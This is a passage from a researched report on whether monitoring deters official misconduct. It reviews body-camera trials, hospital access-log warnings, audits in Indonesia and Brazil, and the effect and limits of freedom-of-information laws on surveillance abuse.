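Officers without cameras often work beside officers who have them. If a colleague's camera restrains both, the measured difference between the groups shrinks. In Washington, about a third of calls involved only officers with cameras, a third only officers without, and a third a mixture, so officers without cameras had one nearby on about half of their calls. If a camera reduced force by 40% among everyone on the scene, and force were equally common on all calls, officers with cameras would use 40% less force and the others 20% less. The first group would then appear to use 25% less force than the second. The Washington results rule out a gap that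 large, but not the gap of about 11% that a true effect of 20% would produce.

Cameras might also change a whole department's habits, including on calls where nobody wears one. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues explore this idea using complaints in *Contagious Accountability* (2016). It would help explain Rialto, where complaints must have fallen on shifts without cameras too. But in Washington, Yokum and colleagues saw no change in force or complaints in either group after the cameras arrived. This check was fairly informal, and according to the *Errata* note, the district-level charts have no accompanying statistical test. Across the Campbell studies, cameras reduced force by 7.3% where mixing between the groups was less likely and by 6.8% where it was more likely, so mixing does not seem to be hiding a large effect on force.

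Perhaps Washington's police had little left to improve. A federal investigation in the late 1990s found a pattern of excessive force, and the department spent years making reforms under outside monitoring. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2017) note in *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* that a 2015 audit found those reforms still in place. If this explanation is right, cameras should do more in troubled departments. Lum and colleagues tested this by separating out five studies of departments that had recently faced an official review or a similar crisis. Complaints fell by 37.9% in those studies and 9.8% in the rest, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance. Use of force fell by 13.1% and 5.9%, a gap that chance could easily explain. The explanation is therefore plausible for complaints but nearly untested for force. A recent review is also an imperfect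 sign of trouble, because it may mean that reform has already begun.

Washington residents often film the police on their phones, which could have restrained officers before they wore body cameras. Yokum and colleagues looked at use of force at night, when fewer people are likely to be filming, and found no significant effect from body cameras then either. But the interval for the night-time results runs from about a 34% fall to a 20% rise, so the researchers could have missed a considerable benefit.

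Underreporting is harder to dismiss because officers write the reports that researchers count. If officers without cameras reported 80% of the force they used, and officers with cameras used 10% less force but reported 95% of it, reported force would be about 7% higher in the camera group. Yokum and colleagues expected that more careful reporting might increase the count of minor force while serious force fell. Both were slightly higher among officers with cameras, but neither difference was significant. They think it implausible that cameras greatly reduced unreported force while leaving reported force almost unchanged. Complaints offer a partial check because the public files them, and complaints did not fall in Washington either.

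### Footage that nobody watches

Another possibility is that officers learn that nobody watches the footage. An officer in Washington who uploads 663 videos a year, averaging about 11 minutes each, produces roughly 120 hours of footage. Watching all the footage from 1,000 such officers would take nearly 70 full-time reviewers. Software can now process footage automatically. Jefferys and colleagues expect it to spare researchers long manual reviews when they measure how officers treat people, but note that its use in evaluating reforms is only beginning.

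If officers behave well at first and relax once they learn how little anyone checks, early trials should show larger effects than later ones. Jefferys and colleagues suggest this may be why force and complaints fell by 31% in two early trials where officers volunteered to wear cameras, compared with 8% in studies where taking part was compulsory. Officers in the early trials may have expected closer scrutiny than their supervisors could manage. But volunteers may also respond better to cameras, and the difference between the two averages is not statistically significant. Lum and colleagues found that effects on force were somewhat weaker in departments that adopted cameras later, but this trend could also be due to chance. In Washington, there was no early benefit that could have faded, because officers with and without cameras behaved alike in the first 90 days.

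Of the 30 studies in the Campbell review, 29 compared officers who wore cameras with officers who did not. In the other, from Uruguay, the officers with cameras also read out a script. No study varied who could watch the footage, how often anyone watched it or what happened afterwards, so none compared departments that review their footage and punish the misconduct they find with departments that only store it.

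Because of the same gap, we can't tell how much police control of footage matters. A department that decides which videos to release can publish the ones that clear its officers and delay the rest. If officers expect that, the camera protects them more than it exposes them. Surveys suggest that many officers see it this way, and Lum and colleagues conclude that officers like cameras mainly as protection against frivolous complaints and one-sided stories. This shows why an officer might welcome a camera without changing his behaviour, but it does not show that public release would change it. A trial could test the effect of police control by randomly assigning some footage to an outside reviewer and leaving the rest with the department.

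Complaint investigations give some indirect evidence about consequences for officers. Video should help an investigator who would otherwise have only the officer's word against the complainant's. In Washington, for every 1,000 officers, investigators upheld about 39 complaints a year in the group without cameras and 17 more in the group with them (interval 11 fewer to 45 more). They left 48 unresolved for lack of facts in the group without cameras and 8 fewer in the camera group (interval 35 fewer to 19 more). Both differences are in the direction expected if footage helps to settle cases, but both could be due to chance. The trial may also understate the benefit, because colleagues' cameras would have filmed some incidents involving officers without one. An upheld complaint is only a finding against the officer, and the figures do not show how many led to a penalty.

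### The street and the search screen

The trials are evidence against the simplest version of the remedy, in which recording officials is enough to restrain them. They are weaker evidence about misconduct itself, because most uses of force are not misconduct. Suppose 5% of the force in Washington was excessive, or about 40 incidents a year per 1,000 officers. If cameras had prevented all of those incidents and changed nothing else, total force would have fallen by 5%, too little for the trial to distinguish from no effect. Researchers studying search logs could avoid this problem by counting forbidden searches directly, if they had a reliable way to find them.

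An analyst who looks up a former partner also has more time to think than an officer in a struggle, who may be in danger and have only seconds to act. The analyst can consider who might read the log, can stop at any moment and has no suspect provoking him. Someone who repeats the search for weeks, as the Milwaukee officer did, has many chances to reconsider. Fear of detection should therefore influence the decision to search more than it influences conduct in a struggle, although the camera trials cannot confirm this.

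Visibility can also add more when officers search a monitoring system than when they are on the street. A person whom an officer hits knows that it happened, and there may be witnesses or someone filming on a phone, so a body camera often records something that several people already saw. But people usually don't know when an officer looks up their movements. Without a log, the chance of detecting misuse may be close to zero, so even occasional checks could multiply it.

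A search log is also easier to keep complete, because the system can record every search and the user can't turn it off. Cameras seemed to work best at the sites where officers similarly had to record everything. Users can still get around a log by borrowing someone else's login or asking another agency for a favour.

But a log entry reveals much less than a video. Footage of an officer striking a handcuffed man needs little explanation, unlike the one-word reasons in Milwaukee's log. Sorting millions of log entries by computer takes far less work than watching thousands of hours of video, but somebody still has to compare the suspicious entries with case files and question whoever made the entries.

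## Experiments with audits, warnings and the feeling of being watched

Hospitals offer a closer parallel to the misuse of search systems than police patrols do, because a nurse who opens the record of a patient she isn't treating does much the same thing as an officer who looks up a former girlfriend's car. At one hospital, researchers tested what happens when someone responds to entries in the access log.

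### An email the same night

Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 medical staff at a large academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged each of them for opening a patient's record without permission when they were not on the team treating that patient. On the night of the breach, 219 of them, chosen at random, received an email telling them that the centre had identified them as having opened a record without a known work purpose, and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email.

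By the end of July, four of the 219 warned employees (2%) had committed another breach, compared with 90 of the 225 who were not warned (40%). Those 90 people committed 326 further breaches, an average of 3.6 each.

There are some doubts about the trial. Its title describes it as nonrandomized, but its methods section describes random selection, and the registry entry, reproduced in MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, lists it as randomized. The registry also lists Protenus, which sells software for detecting such breaches, as lead sponsor. Culbertson was the company's chief executive and co-founder, according to Protenus' *JAMA Open Network Article*. Still, a small flaw in the selection is very unlikely to explain the difference between 40% and 2%.

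It is less clear why the email worked. It reminded people of the rule, showed them that someone had noticed, and implied that they might be punished. Some staff may not have known that they needed written authorisation to open even a relative's record. The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, and then disciplined everyone, so the fall came before any punishment, though recipients had good reason to expect it. In terms of the deterrence formula, the email probably raised employees' own estimates of p, the chance of detection, from very low to nearly 1.

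Everyone in the trial had already broken the rule, in a hospital that used software to detect such breaches. The trial therefore shows that a warning stops known offenders from repeating the offence, but not whether warnings deter staff who haven't been caught. A warning sent after a first offence also can't prevent that offence, which limits how much misuse warnings can prevent. The share of repeat offenders was 95% lower among warned staff, but total breaches per person, counting the first, were 58% lower (1.02 against 2.45).

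Nearly all the repeat breaches (313 of the 326, and all four among warned staff) involved the same patient as the first breach. Josue Ayala's 179 searches in Milwaukee also concerned just two people, and an email after the first search might have stopped him, or taught him to borrow a colleague's login. Jiang and colleagues counted repeat breaches with the same monitoring system that the emails had just made staff aware of, so they would have missed anyone who began using a colleague's login.

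The hospital also knew who was treating whom, an advantage that most police departments lack. Later checks confirmed that every flagged access was a breach. If a police department sent a warning whenever an officer typed a vague reason, honest officers would get so many warnings that they would soon stop reading them.

The evidence from hospitals is weaker for staff who have not been caught. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* reports a survey of 303 employees at a Taiwanese medical centre. Those who thought penalties were more certain or more severe expressed a stronger intention to follow the privacy policy. But what people intend, or say they intend, may differ a good deal from what they do alone at a screen.

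### Certain audits on Indonesian roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested the threat of an audit on people whom nobody had yet accused. The experiment covered 608 villages in Java that were each about to surface a dirt road, typically with around $8,800 from a national programme. Officials could steal by billing for rock that never arrived or wages they never paid. Before construction began, a random group of villages learned that government auditors would certainly inspect their project. The rest faced the usual audit chance of about 4%. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

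Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. After the roads were finished, his engineers dug core samples to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel each one contained, while other staff asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He compared the resulting cost estimate with what the village claimed to have spent. He also built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost when nobody steals any. Studies of search logs usually lack an independent measure of this kind.

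Missing spending averaged 27.7% in villages with the ordinary audit risk and 19.2% in villages certain of an audit, a drop of 8.5 percentage points, or about 30%. Other analyses of the data estimate the drop at roughly 5 to 9 percentage points. Villages that auditors had already visited once during construction did no better than villages still waiting for their first visit, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any correction the auditors made.

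Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when villages were certain to be audited, because an audit did not guarantee punishment. The auditors found some fault in 90% of villages, but most faults were procedural. In one village they could find no receipt for 300 sacks of cement, which was suspicious but didn't prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were also rare. The threat of an audit worked best on village heads who faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose from exposure. Olken estimates that audits cut missing spending in their villages to about 6%.

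Some of the corruption also appears to have shifted to hiring. The auditors checked accounts and inspected roads, but they did not check who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. These are large increases, since only 30% of households had such work on average. Olken found no clear increase for villagers with many social ties, whom officials might also have trusted, and relatives tended to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Both findings make it less likely that officials facing an audit simply wanted workers they could trust. Wages paid to relatives who turn up for work don't count as missing money, so the measured fall in missing money may overstate the fall in corruption.

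Olken separately tested whether villagers could monitor spending as the auditors did. Officials had to account for their spending at public meetings, but Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally decided whom to invite. Olken's team distributed 300 or 500 extra invitations in some villages, and in others added an anonymous comment form. Invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

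These averages hide two successes. Invitations cut the share of wage money that went missing from 37% to 18% but did not change theft of materials. Labourers have a personal reason to speak up when an official pockets their pay, whereas a thinner layer of rock harms each villager very little. Comment forms reduced missing spending by 5 to 9 percentage points where schools handed them out, although some of these estimates are imprecise. The forms had no effect where neighbourhood heads distributed them, apparently because the heads chose people who would comment favourably on the project.

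Publishing a search log is closer to inviting villagers to scrutinise a project than to sending auditors. A woman whom an officer is tracking has a personal reason to check the log, as the unpaid labourer did, but she must be able to find herself in it. Other residents have little reason to read it. If the police department decides who may see the log or where complaints go, it can influence who scrutinises it, as the neighbourhood heads could.

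### Random audits in Brazil

Brazil's audit programme shows whether an inspection still affects behaviour after the inspectors leave. Since 2003 the federal comptroller has chosen municipalities by public lottery and sent teams of 10 to 15 auditors for a week or two to examine how they used federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) used later rounds of the lottery to compare municipalities that had been audited before with those facing their first audit. Auditors applied the same procedures to both groups, so the chance of detecting corruption should have been about equal unless mayors had learned from the earlier audit how to hide it better.

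Auditors found 7.9% fewer corrupt acts in municipalities that had been audited before. In one case of corruption, a school served no lunches for a year although the municipality had received the money for them. Mismanagement, such as badly completed paperwork, did not measurably change. Mayors are not prosecuted for paperwork errors, so even the small effort needed to avoid them may not have seemed worthwhile.

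The lasting effect of an old audit is surprising because it did not make another one more likely, and the lottery rules even excluded a municipality for several rounds afterwards. Avis and colleagues attribute the effect to mayors' beliefs about their chance of being audited. That chance ranged from about 9% to 26% over a four-year term, depending on the state, but mayors couldn't know how many lotteries the government would hold, so they guessed from their own and their neighbours' experience. Each audited neighbour was associated with 7.5% less corruption in municipalities with local AM radio and 10.4% less in those with local television. Without local media, neighbours' audits had no detectable effect.

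The radio result suggests that news of an audit can deter people whom no auditor has visited, which the hospital trial did not show. The 7.9% is therefore probably too low, since some mayors in the comparison group had also heard the news.

Both simple comparisons and a mathematical model suggest that audits reduced corruption more through the threat of prosecution than through elections. After an audit, a municipality was 20% more likely to face legal action, meaning a police crackdown on corruption or the conviction of its mayor. This increase was concentrated in places with a judicial district. Second-term mayors could not run again, so voters had less hold over them, yet their response to audits was not measurably weaker than that of first-term mayors. Because these comparisons are imprecise, Avis and colleagues fitted a model of how mayors and voters behave. In the model, 72% of the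 reduction in corruption comes from legal and other consequences outside elections, 28% from mayors' fear of losing an election, and less than 1% from voters actually replacing corrupt mayors with better ones. The exact shares depend on the model's assumptions, and the "legal" share can include damage to a mayor's reputation.

Avis and colleagues looked for the displacement that Olken had found. Audited mayors did not switch between embezzlement, rigged contracts and inflated invoices, or move their budgets into areas where corruption is less common. The researchers can't rule out that mayors hid their corruption better, but hiding it was difficult because the programmes under audit changed from one lottery to the next. In Indonesia, by contrast, a letter had told each village in advance what the auditors would cover, which did not include nepotism.

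Predictable timing may also weaken an audit. Avis and colleagues describe research on Puerto Rico, where municipalities could anticipate their audits. Reports released just before an election reduced corruption for a short time, but the effect disappeared by later rounds.

Audits can have an effect even when they are not certain. In another Brazilian experiment that Avis and colleagues summarise, the comptroller told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points and reduced the share of purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%. In Olken's experiment, a rise of 96 points cut missing spending by 30%. The countries and measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results fit Olken's suggestion that a 25% or 50% chance of an audit might achieve most of what a certain audit does. Auditing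 less often would also save money. In Olken's villages, each audit cost $335 and reduced theft by $468.

### When the monitoring goes on for years

The hospital email trial lasted seven months. A much longer study, *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015), analysed three and a half years of data on hand cleaning by staff in 71 units at 42 hospitals. More than 5,200 caregivers wore radio badges that recorded when they used a sanitiser dispenser, and managers could see each person's record. Units switched the system on on different dates, so the researchers could separate its effect from general trends in hygiene.

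According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, use of the dispensers immediately rose from 28.4 to 46 times a day per bed. It kept rising until the twentieth month, then began to decline. After three years it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring, still far higher than before the badges. The researchers calculated that at that rate of decline, the whole gain would take ten years to disappear.

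After nine units stopped monitoring individuals, their hand hygiene became worse than it had been before monitoring began. The researchers suspect that the badges had "crowded out" conscience, so that staff who once cleaned their hands for the patient's sake came to do it because of the badge, and had neither reason once the badge was gone. But Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, acknowledged in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* that they had no data on the psychology. Nobody chose the nine units at random, so hand hygiene may instead have worsened because hospitals that gave up on monitoring had lost interest in hand hygiene generally.

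Units where staff already cleaned their hands more often gained more from the badges. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to improve a bad department by monitoring it, although the body camera trials gave weak evidence of the opposite pattern for complaints. Managers may partly explain this, since they decide whether to raise a poor record with the employee. RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* reports that the researchers used data from the company that sold the system and did not visit the hospitals. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the effect came from the badges and how much from conversations about them.

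Skipping the sanitiser is careless rather than abusive, and its closest equivalent in a search system is leaving out a case number. An officer who wants to stalk someone has a stronger motive than a nurse in a hurry. Still, the hygiene results show that short trials can mislead. The gains were still growing at seven months, so a trial that ended then would have missed both the decline and the relapse. The hospital emails could also become less effective over time, especially if staff learned that no penalty followed them.

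### Watching eyes

Some psychologists have proposed that people behave better when they feel watched, even if they know nobody is there. In 2006 Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts published *Cues of Being Watched Enhance Cooperation in a Real-World Setting*, a study of a university coffee room where people paid for drinks through an honesty box. They displayed a picture of eyes above the prices in some weeks and flowers in others. People paid nearly three times as much in the weeks with eyes. If this effect held generally, a department could reduce misuse by putting a picture of eyes on the login page.

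Later research supports only part of the idea. In *Artificial Surveillance Cues Do Not Increase Generosity* (2017), Stefanie Northover and colleagues pooled the experiments on generosity and found that images of eyes did not increase the average amount people gave or their likelihood of giving at all. In *Do 'Watching Eyes' Influence Antisocial Behavior?* (2019), Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox found that, across 15 experiments, images of eyes reduced the risk of antisocial behaviour, such as littering and theft, by about 35%.

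The two results are compatible if people care more about being seen to break a rule than about being seen to give nothing. The coffee drinkers fit this explanation, since taking a drink without paying is closer to petty theft than to stinginess. But 15 experiments is a small sample, and researchers are more likely to publish a striking success than a failure, so the true effect on antisocial behaviour may be smaller.

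Misuse of a search system is antisocial behaviour, which is mildly encouraging. However, an experiment on bicycle theft shows how easily the effect can move the problem elsewhere. Nettle, Nott and Bateson put up signs on a university campus with a pair of eyes and a warning that thieves were being watched. Thefts fell by 62% at the places with signs and rose by 65% at the places without them.

Experience can also weaken the effect of a picture. In the hospital records trial, real software monitored the unwarned staff, yet 40% of them looked at records again after the first time brought no response. Police officers would probably also come to ignore a login page notice saying that the department monitors all searches if they never heard from anyone who did the monitoring.

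### What an audit of searches would need

The experiments suggest that random checks with a quick personal response work better than a general announcement that somebody may be looking. Suppose a police department reviews a random 5% of searches each day and questions the officer the same evening if a search has no matching case. An officer who looks up a former partner 20 times has a 64% chance that at least one of those searches will be reviewed. An officer who does so once has only a 5% chance, so the department would have to deter him through what he hears about colleagues, as the Brazilian mayors heard about their neighbours on the radio. The reviewers would also have to vary what they check, or officers would learn to make improper searches where nobody looks.

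The department would have to keep this up, because the hygiene study suggests that the effects of even a successful programme can start to fade after about two years, and that stopping it may leave behaviour worse than before. The threat of a penalty also has to remain believable. The Indonesian auditors found many faults that led to no action, and the Brazilian audits seem to have worked mainly because police and prosecutors used what the auditors found.

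## What freedom of information laws have done to official misconduct

Freedom of information laws let outsiders ask for records of what officials have done. Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, a person writes to a federal agency describing the records she wants. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond, or up to 30 in unusual circumstances. Its staff look for the records, black out anything that falls under one of nine exemptions and release the rest. If she objects to the result, she can appeal within the agency and then sue. Every US state and many other countries have similar laws.

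A records law might reduce abuse in three ways. Officials may behave better for fear that a stranger will read their emails. A requester may find evidence of an offence, which managers or prosecutors can punish. And records may expose a harmful practice that the rules allow, which may persuade legislators to change the rules. The first two depend on p, the chance of detection in the deterrence formula, and on someone willing to impose a penalty.

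### Convictions in US states

Cordis and Warren (2014), in *Sunshine as disinfectant*, examined corruption convictions of state and local officials in US states that replaced a weak records law with a strong one. Convictions roughly doubled after the switch, then declined over time. They interpret the rise as better detection and the later decline as a sign that officials were committing about 20% fewer corrupt acts.

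For example, if prosecutors won convictions for 10 of every 100 corrupt acts, a strong law that doubled this share would raise convictions to 20. If the number of corrupt acts later fell to 80, convictions would fall to 16, still more than the 10 before the law.

State records laws don't apply to federal officials, and their conviction rate showed no similar change. This makes a general crackdown on corruption a less likely explanation. The changes among officials subject to the laws were larger where the media covered politics more intensely, and where the new law imposed strong liability on officials who broke it.

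However, the 20% estimate depends on detection staying at its new level. If officials began settling sensitive matters by phone, the share of offences ending in conviction could fall from 20% to 16%, and convictions would fall from 20 to 16 with no change in corruption. A new law may also expose offences from many earlier years at once, and convictions would then drop once prosecutors finished the old cases.

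*Is Sunlight Really a Good Disinfectant?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2016) reviews this research and discusses a similar state-level study in which the rise in convictions was only weakly significant. The reviewer favours records laws but thinks the researchers were too quick to credit the rise to better detection. States often strengthen their laws after a scandal, when more prosecutions may already be on the way.

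### Perceived corruption across countries

Researchers who compare countries mostly rely on ratings of how corrupt a government appears. These ratings have the same problem as conviction counts, since a newspaper that uses a new law to expose old bribes will make the government look more corrupt.

In *Freedom of information acts and public sector corruption* (2010), Escaleras, Lin and Register used statistical matching to compare countries that have a records law with similar countries that don't. The Global Anticorruption Blog summarises what appears to be this study, covering 128 countries from 1984 to 2003. According to the blog, adopting a law had no significant overall relationship with later changes in perceived corruption, but in developing countries perceived corruption rose after adoption.

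Costa (2013), in *Do Freedom of Information Laws Decrease Corruption?*, compared ratings of perceived corruption before and after countries adopted these laws. Perceived corruption rose in the first few years and did not fall significantly in the long term. The rise seems to have occurred in countries with a free press. That fits the idea that journalists were exposing existing corruption, because it is hard to see why a free press would make officials more corrupt.

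Vadlamannati and Cooray (2017), in *Transparency Pays?*, found a similar rise across 132 countries between 1990 and 2011. The rise was stronger where the media were freer, campaign groups more active and party competition stiffer. Unlike Costa, they found that perceived corruption tended to decline the longer a law had been in force.

Vadlamannati and Cooray tried to account for the possibility that corruption scandals lead countries to adopt laws, instead of the other way round. They used instrumental variables, a method that relies on an outside factor that affects whether a country adopts a law but has no other effect on its corruption rating. Such factors are hard to find, and nobody can fully check that they meet the second condition. The Global Anticorruption Blog review found the earlier studies' attempts to deal with reverse causation unconvincing.

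The disagreement about the long run is difficult to resolve with corruption ratings, which may improve because officials take fewer bribes or because the public has got used to stories of corruption. Countries that have had a records law for decades also tend to differ from recent adopters in other ways. Vadlamannati and Cooray also link records laws, especially strong ones, to more efficient bureaucracies in *Do freedom of information laws improve bureaucratic efficiency?*, but an efficient office can still break rules.

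The state study is better evidence than the country studies because it counts convictions and has a comparison group of officials the laws did not cover. It suggests that the laws moderately reduce corruption in places where reporters use the records and prosecutors act on the findings. It does not show what would happen in a department whose managers ignore exposed misconduct.

### Experiments in Mexico, Peru and New York

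A direct test would be to tell a random group of officials to expect records requests and then measure their misconduct. The political scientist Paul Lagunes has come close in several experiments. For *Dynamic Transparency*, Lagunes and Pocasangre sent identical requests to Mexican government bodies in 2007, 2013 and 2015. By 2015 the bodies answered more often and provided more information, but took longer. This tested whether officials obeyed the records law, but not whether the law made them more honest.

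Lagunes (2015), in *Monitoring as a Democratic Imperative*, tested honesty more directly in the permit office of a Mexican city. Taylor (2023), in *Paul Lagunes, The Eye and the Whip*, a review of Lagunes's book, identifies the city as Querétaro. The experiment covered 100 building applications. Officials knew that Lagunes would check the documents for half of them, chosen at random, but not that he was also checking the other half for comparison. He reports that 63% of applications in the city had at least one significant irregularity.

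At first, knowing that Lagunes would check their work made no difference to officials. After eight weeks, the city's buildings secretary received an interim report and told the staff to be more careful. Officials then became stricter with the half of the applications they knew Lagunes would read. The secretary's warning alone should have improved both halves, so the gap between them suggests that officials responded to the combination of an outside reader and a boss who might act. But this was a single office, with only 50 applications in each half.

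A larger experiment in Peru involved 200 district governments that were building roads, markets and other public works. Half of them received four letters over 14 months (Lagunes 2019, *Guardians of Accountability*). In some, the anticorruption group Proética said it was monitoring a particular project through a public online register and would share its findings with the national comptroller. The comptroller's office, which can refer officials for prosecution, wrote to confirm that it was working with Proética.

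The letters reduced the cost of the monitored projects by about 15%, or $91,000 each, without slowing them down, so officials did not seem to become too afraid of criticism to build. By chance, the districts that received no letters had larger project budgets, and Lagunes adjusted for this. According to EGAP's *The Oversight of Corruption and Inefficiency in Local Public Works in Peru*, the saving without adjustments would have been about $140,000. Some of the saving may have come from less waste rather than less theft. Because no district received letters from Proética alone, the experiment can't show whether the group would have had any effect without the comptroller's backing.

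In New York, Lagunes and Yanying Hao announced audits of property tax assessments without threatening punishment. Taylor reports that the experiment covered 211 properties and found no effect. This may be because there was no threat, or because there was little corruption to deter, since the city had broken up a large bribery scheme there years earlier.

None of the three monitoring experiments used records requests. Lagunes had the permit office's cooperation, and Proética had the comptroller's support. An ordinary requester has no such backing, so the closest comparison is the first eight weeks in Querétaro, when officials knew that someone would read their files but did not change their behaviour. Lagunes argues that governments tend to favour transparency measures while avoiding the risks of confronting corrupt officials.

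### What US agencies release

A requester also depends on the agency she is investigating to find the records and decide what to withhold. Body camera trials had a similar problem where officers could choose when to record. ProMarket (2026) reports that corruption in a US state influences how transparent its government is around elections, when voters would find the information most useful.

Federal agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year and closed 1.64 million. According to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), they closed about half of these after deciding whether any exemption applied. They released the records in full in 18.9% of those cases, released them in part in 74.8% and withheld everything in 6.3%. The most common reason for closing the rest was that they found no records.

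The department emphasises that 93.7% of the requests decided on the exemptions led to a full or partial release. That figure is a poor measure of how much people learned, because a partial release may be missing one phone number or nearly every sentence. Only 9.5% of all closed requests ended in a full release. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024* put full releases in the previous year at 12%, already a record low. If that figure is also a share of all closed requests, the decline has continued.

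At the end of the 2025 fiscal year, 339,671 requests had passed their legal deadline, 27% more than a year earlier and over three times as many as in 2015. Overdue appeals more than doubled, to 11,652. Requests had increased by 14%. *Is There Anyone Who Can Respond to My FOIA Requests?* (Shaw, 2026) describes bounced emails and broken request websites, and cites government data showing that more than 600 of the information specialists who handle requests had resigned or lost their jobs since the start of President Trump's second term.

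OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the federal office that mediates records disputes, compares staffing and backlogs at 25 large agencies. Their full-time FOIA staff fell by 16% overall. The Department of Homeland Security, which has about half of the government's backlog, lost 30% of its FOIA staff. The Small Business Administration increased its staff by half and cut its backlog by 73%. The comparison does not prove that staffing explains the delays, because agencies receive different kinds of requests. But it is consistent with Selin and Butcher (2024), who studied US state laws and concluded that records laws have little effect without a strong administration to carry them out.

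Delay also weakens deterrence. In the earlier example, an officer who gained $200 from a forbidden search faced an expected loss of $500 once his department published its log. If people could see the log only by filing a request that took years, and 60% of offenders had retired or changed jobs before anyone read it, the expected loss would fall to $200, which is no more than he gained.

### Asking about surveillance

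Requests about surveillance face further obstacles. FOIA exempts properly classified national security information, records that other laws keep secret, and law enforcement techniques whose release could help people evade the law. Of all the exemptions agencies cited in 2025, 23% were for law enforcement techniques and guidelines, and 0.2% were for national security. Homeland Security receives 60% of all federal requests and dominates these totals, so they don't show how often intelligence agencies use the national security exemption.

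The two privacy exemptions accounted for 61% of exemption uses. There is good reason to protect the privacy of people agencies monitor, but the exemptions can also protect the officials who do the monitoring. A journalist who requests the disciplinary files of analysts who misused a database may receive them with the names removed, or be refused them entirely.

Agencies can also refuse to say whether they have any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked about the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had relevant records.

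This kind of refusal has a sound purpose. If an intelligence agency told people when it was not watching them, anyone who got a refusal would know she was a target. The agency therefore has to give everyone the same answer. But a woman whose former partner works at the agency and has looked up her calls will get that answer too, so she cannot find out about the misuse.

FOIA lets agencies treat a few especially sensitive categories of records as excluded from the law altogether. A requester may then get the same reply as if no records existed. Agencies used these exclusions 75 times in 2025, 34 of them at the Department of Justice.

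Companies that sell surveillance equipment are another source of secrecy. FOIA exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, though this exemption made up only 0.7% of those agencies cited in 2025. Confidentiality agreements can do more to stop local police from disclosing information. The FBI made police sign them before buying cell-site simulators, which imitate a phone mast to locate nearby phones. The New York Civil Liberties Union sued the sheriff of Erie County, New York, under the state's records law and obtained his agreement in 2015. It required him to tell the FBI about records requests concerning the device, and to drop a prosecution if the FBI asked him to in order to keep the details secret. The records also showed that his office had used the device 47 times in about four years and had obtained a court order only once.

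### Geofeedia and Hemisphere

Disclosure led three social media companies to stop supplying data to Geofeedia, whose software let police search posts by location. In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California sent records requests to dozens of California law enforcement agencies. The emails it received showed Geofeedia promoting its product as a way to monitor protests. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter then cut off the company's access, and the following year Facebook and Instagram explicitly banned developers from using their data for surveillance tools.

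The complaint was about authorised abuse, since the police had not necessarily broken any rule. It succeeded because the social media companies could end the practice themselves and risked losing users if they didn't. But the ban did not end the business. In 2023 Facebook's parent company sued another surveillance firm, Voyager Labs, alleging that it used fake accounts to collect people's data.

The Hemisphere programme continued after it was exposed. Under the programme, the telephone company AT&T let drug investigators search its call records going back to 1987 without a judge's approval. An activist, Drew Hendricks, obtained training slides about Hemisphere through requests to West Coast police agencies, and The New York Times reported on them in 2013. The slides included an instruction to investigators never to mention Hemisphere in official documents.

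The White House soon stopped funding Hemisphere, but police agencies could still pay AT&T directly. Ten years later Senator Ron Wyden complained in a public letter to the attorney general that the searches were continuing under the name Data Analytical Services, and that federal funding had resumed. The agencies that could have ended Hemisphere wanted it, and AT&T was being paid for it. Unlike the social media companies, AT&T did not publicly withdraw. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they fit the prediction that exposure does little unless it reaches someone with both the power and a reason to act.

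### Leaks, lawsuits and ordinary requests

Some critics of FOIA argue that leaks and lawsuits have revealed more surveillance abuse than ordinary requests have. The history of the largest secret programmes mostly supports them. In 1971 burglars stole files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies to newspapers. One document carried, without explanation, the word COINTELPRO, the name of a secret FBI campaign to disrupt political groups. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, formally ended the campaign within weeks of the burglary because he feared further exposure. Carl Stern, a television reporter, asked the FBI what the word meant, and when it refused to say, he sued under FOIA. He obtained documents about the campaign in December 1973.

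The same sequence occurred after Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked documents in June 2013 showing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had been suing under FOIA since 2011 to learn how the government interpreted the law behind this programme, but the government released important court opinions in that case only after the leak. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

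In both examples, requesters knew what to ask for because of the leak. A request has to describe the records, which is difficult when the programme's existence is secret. Secrecy also makes it hard to sue. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another NSA surveillance programme because the people suing could not prove that the agency had intercepted their communications.

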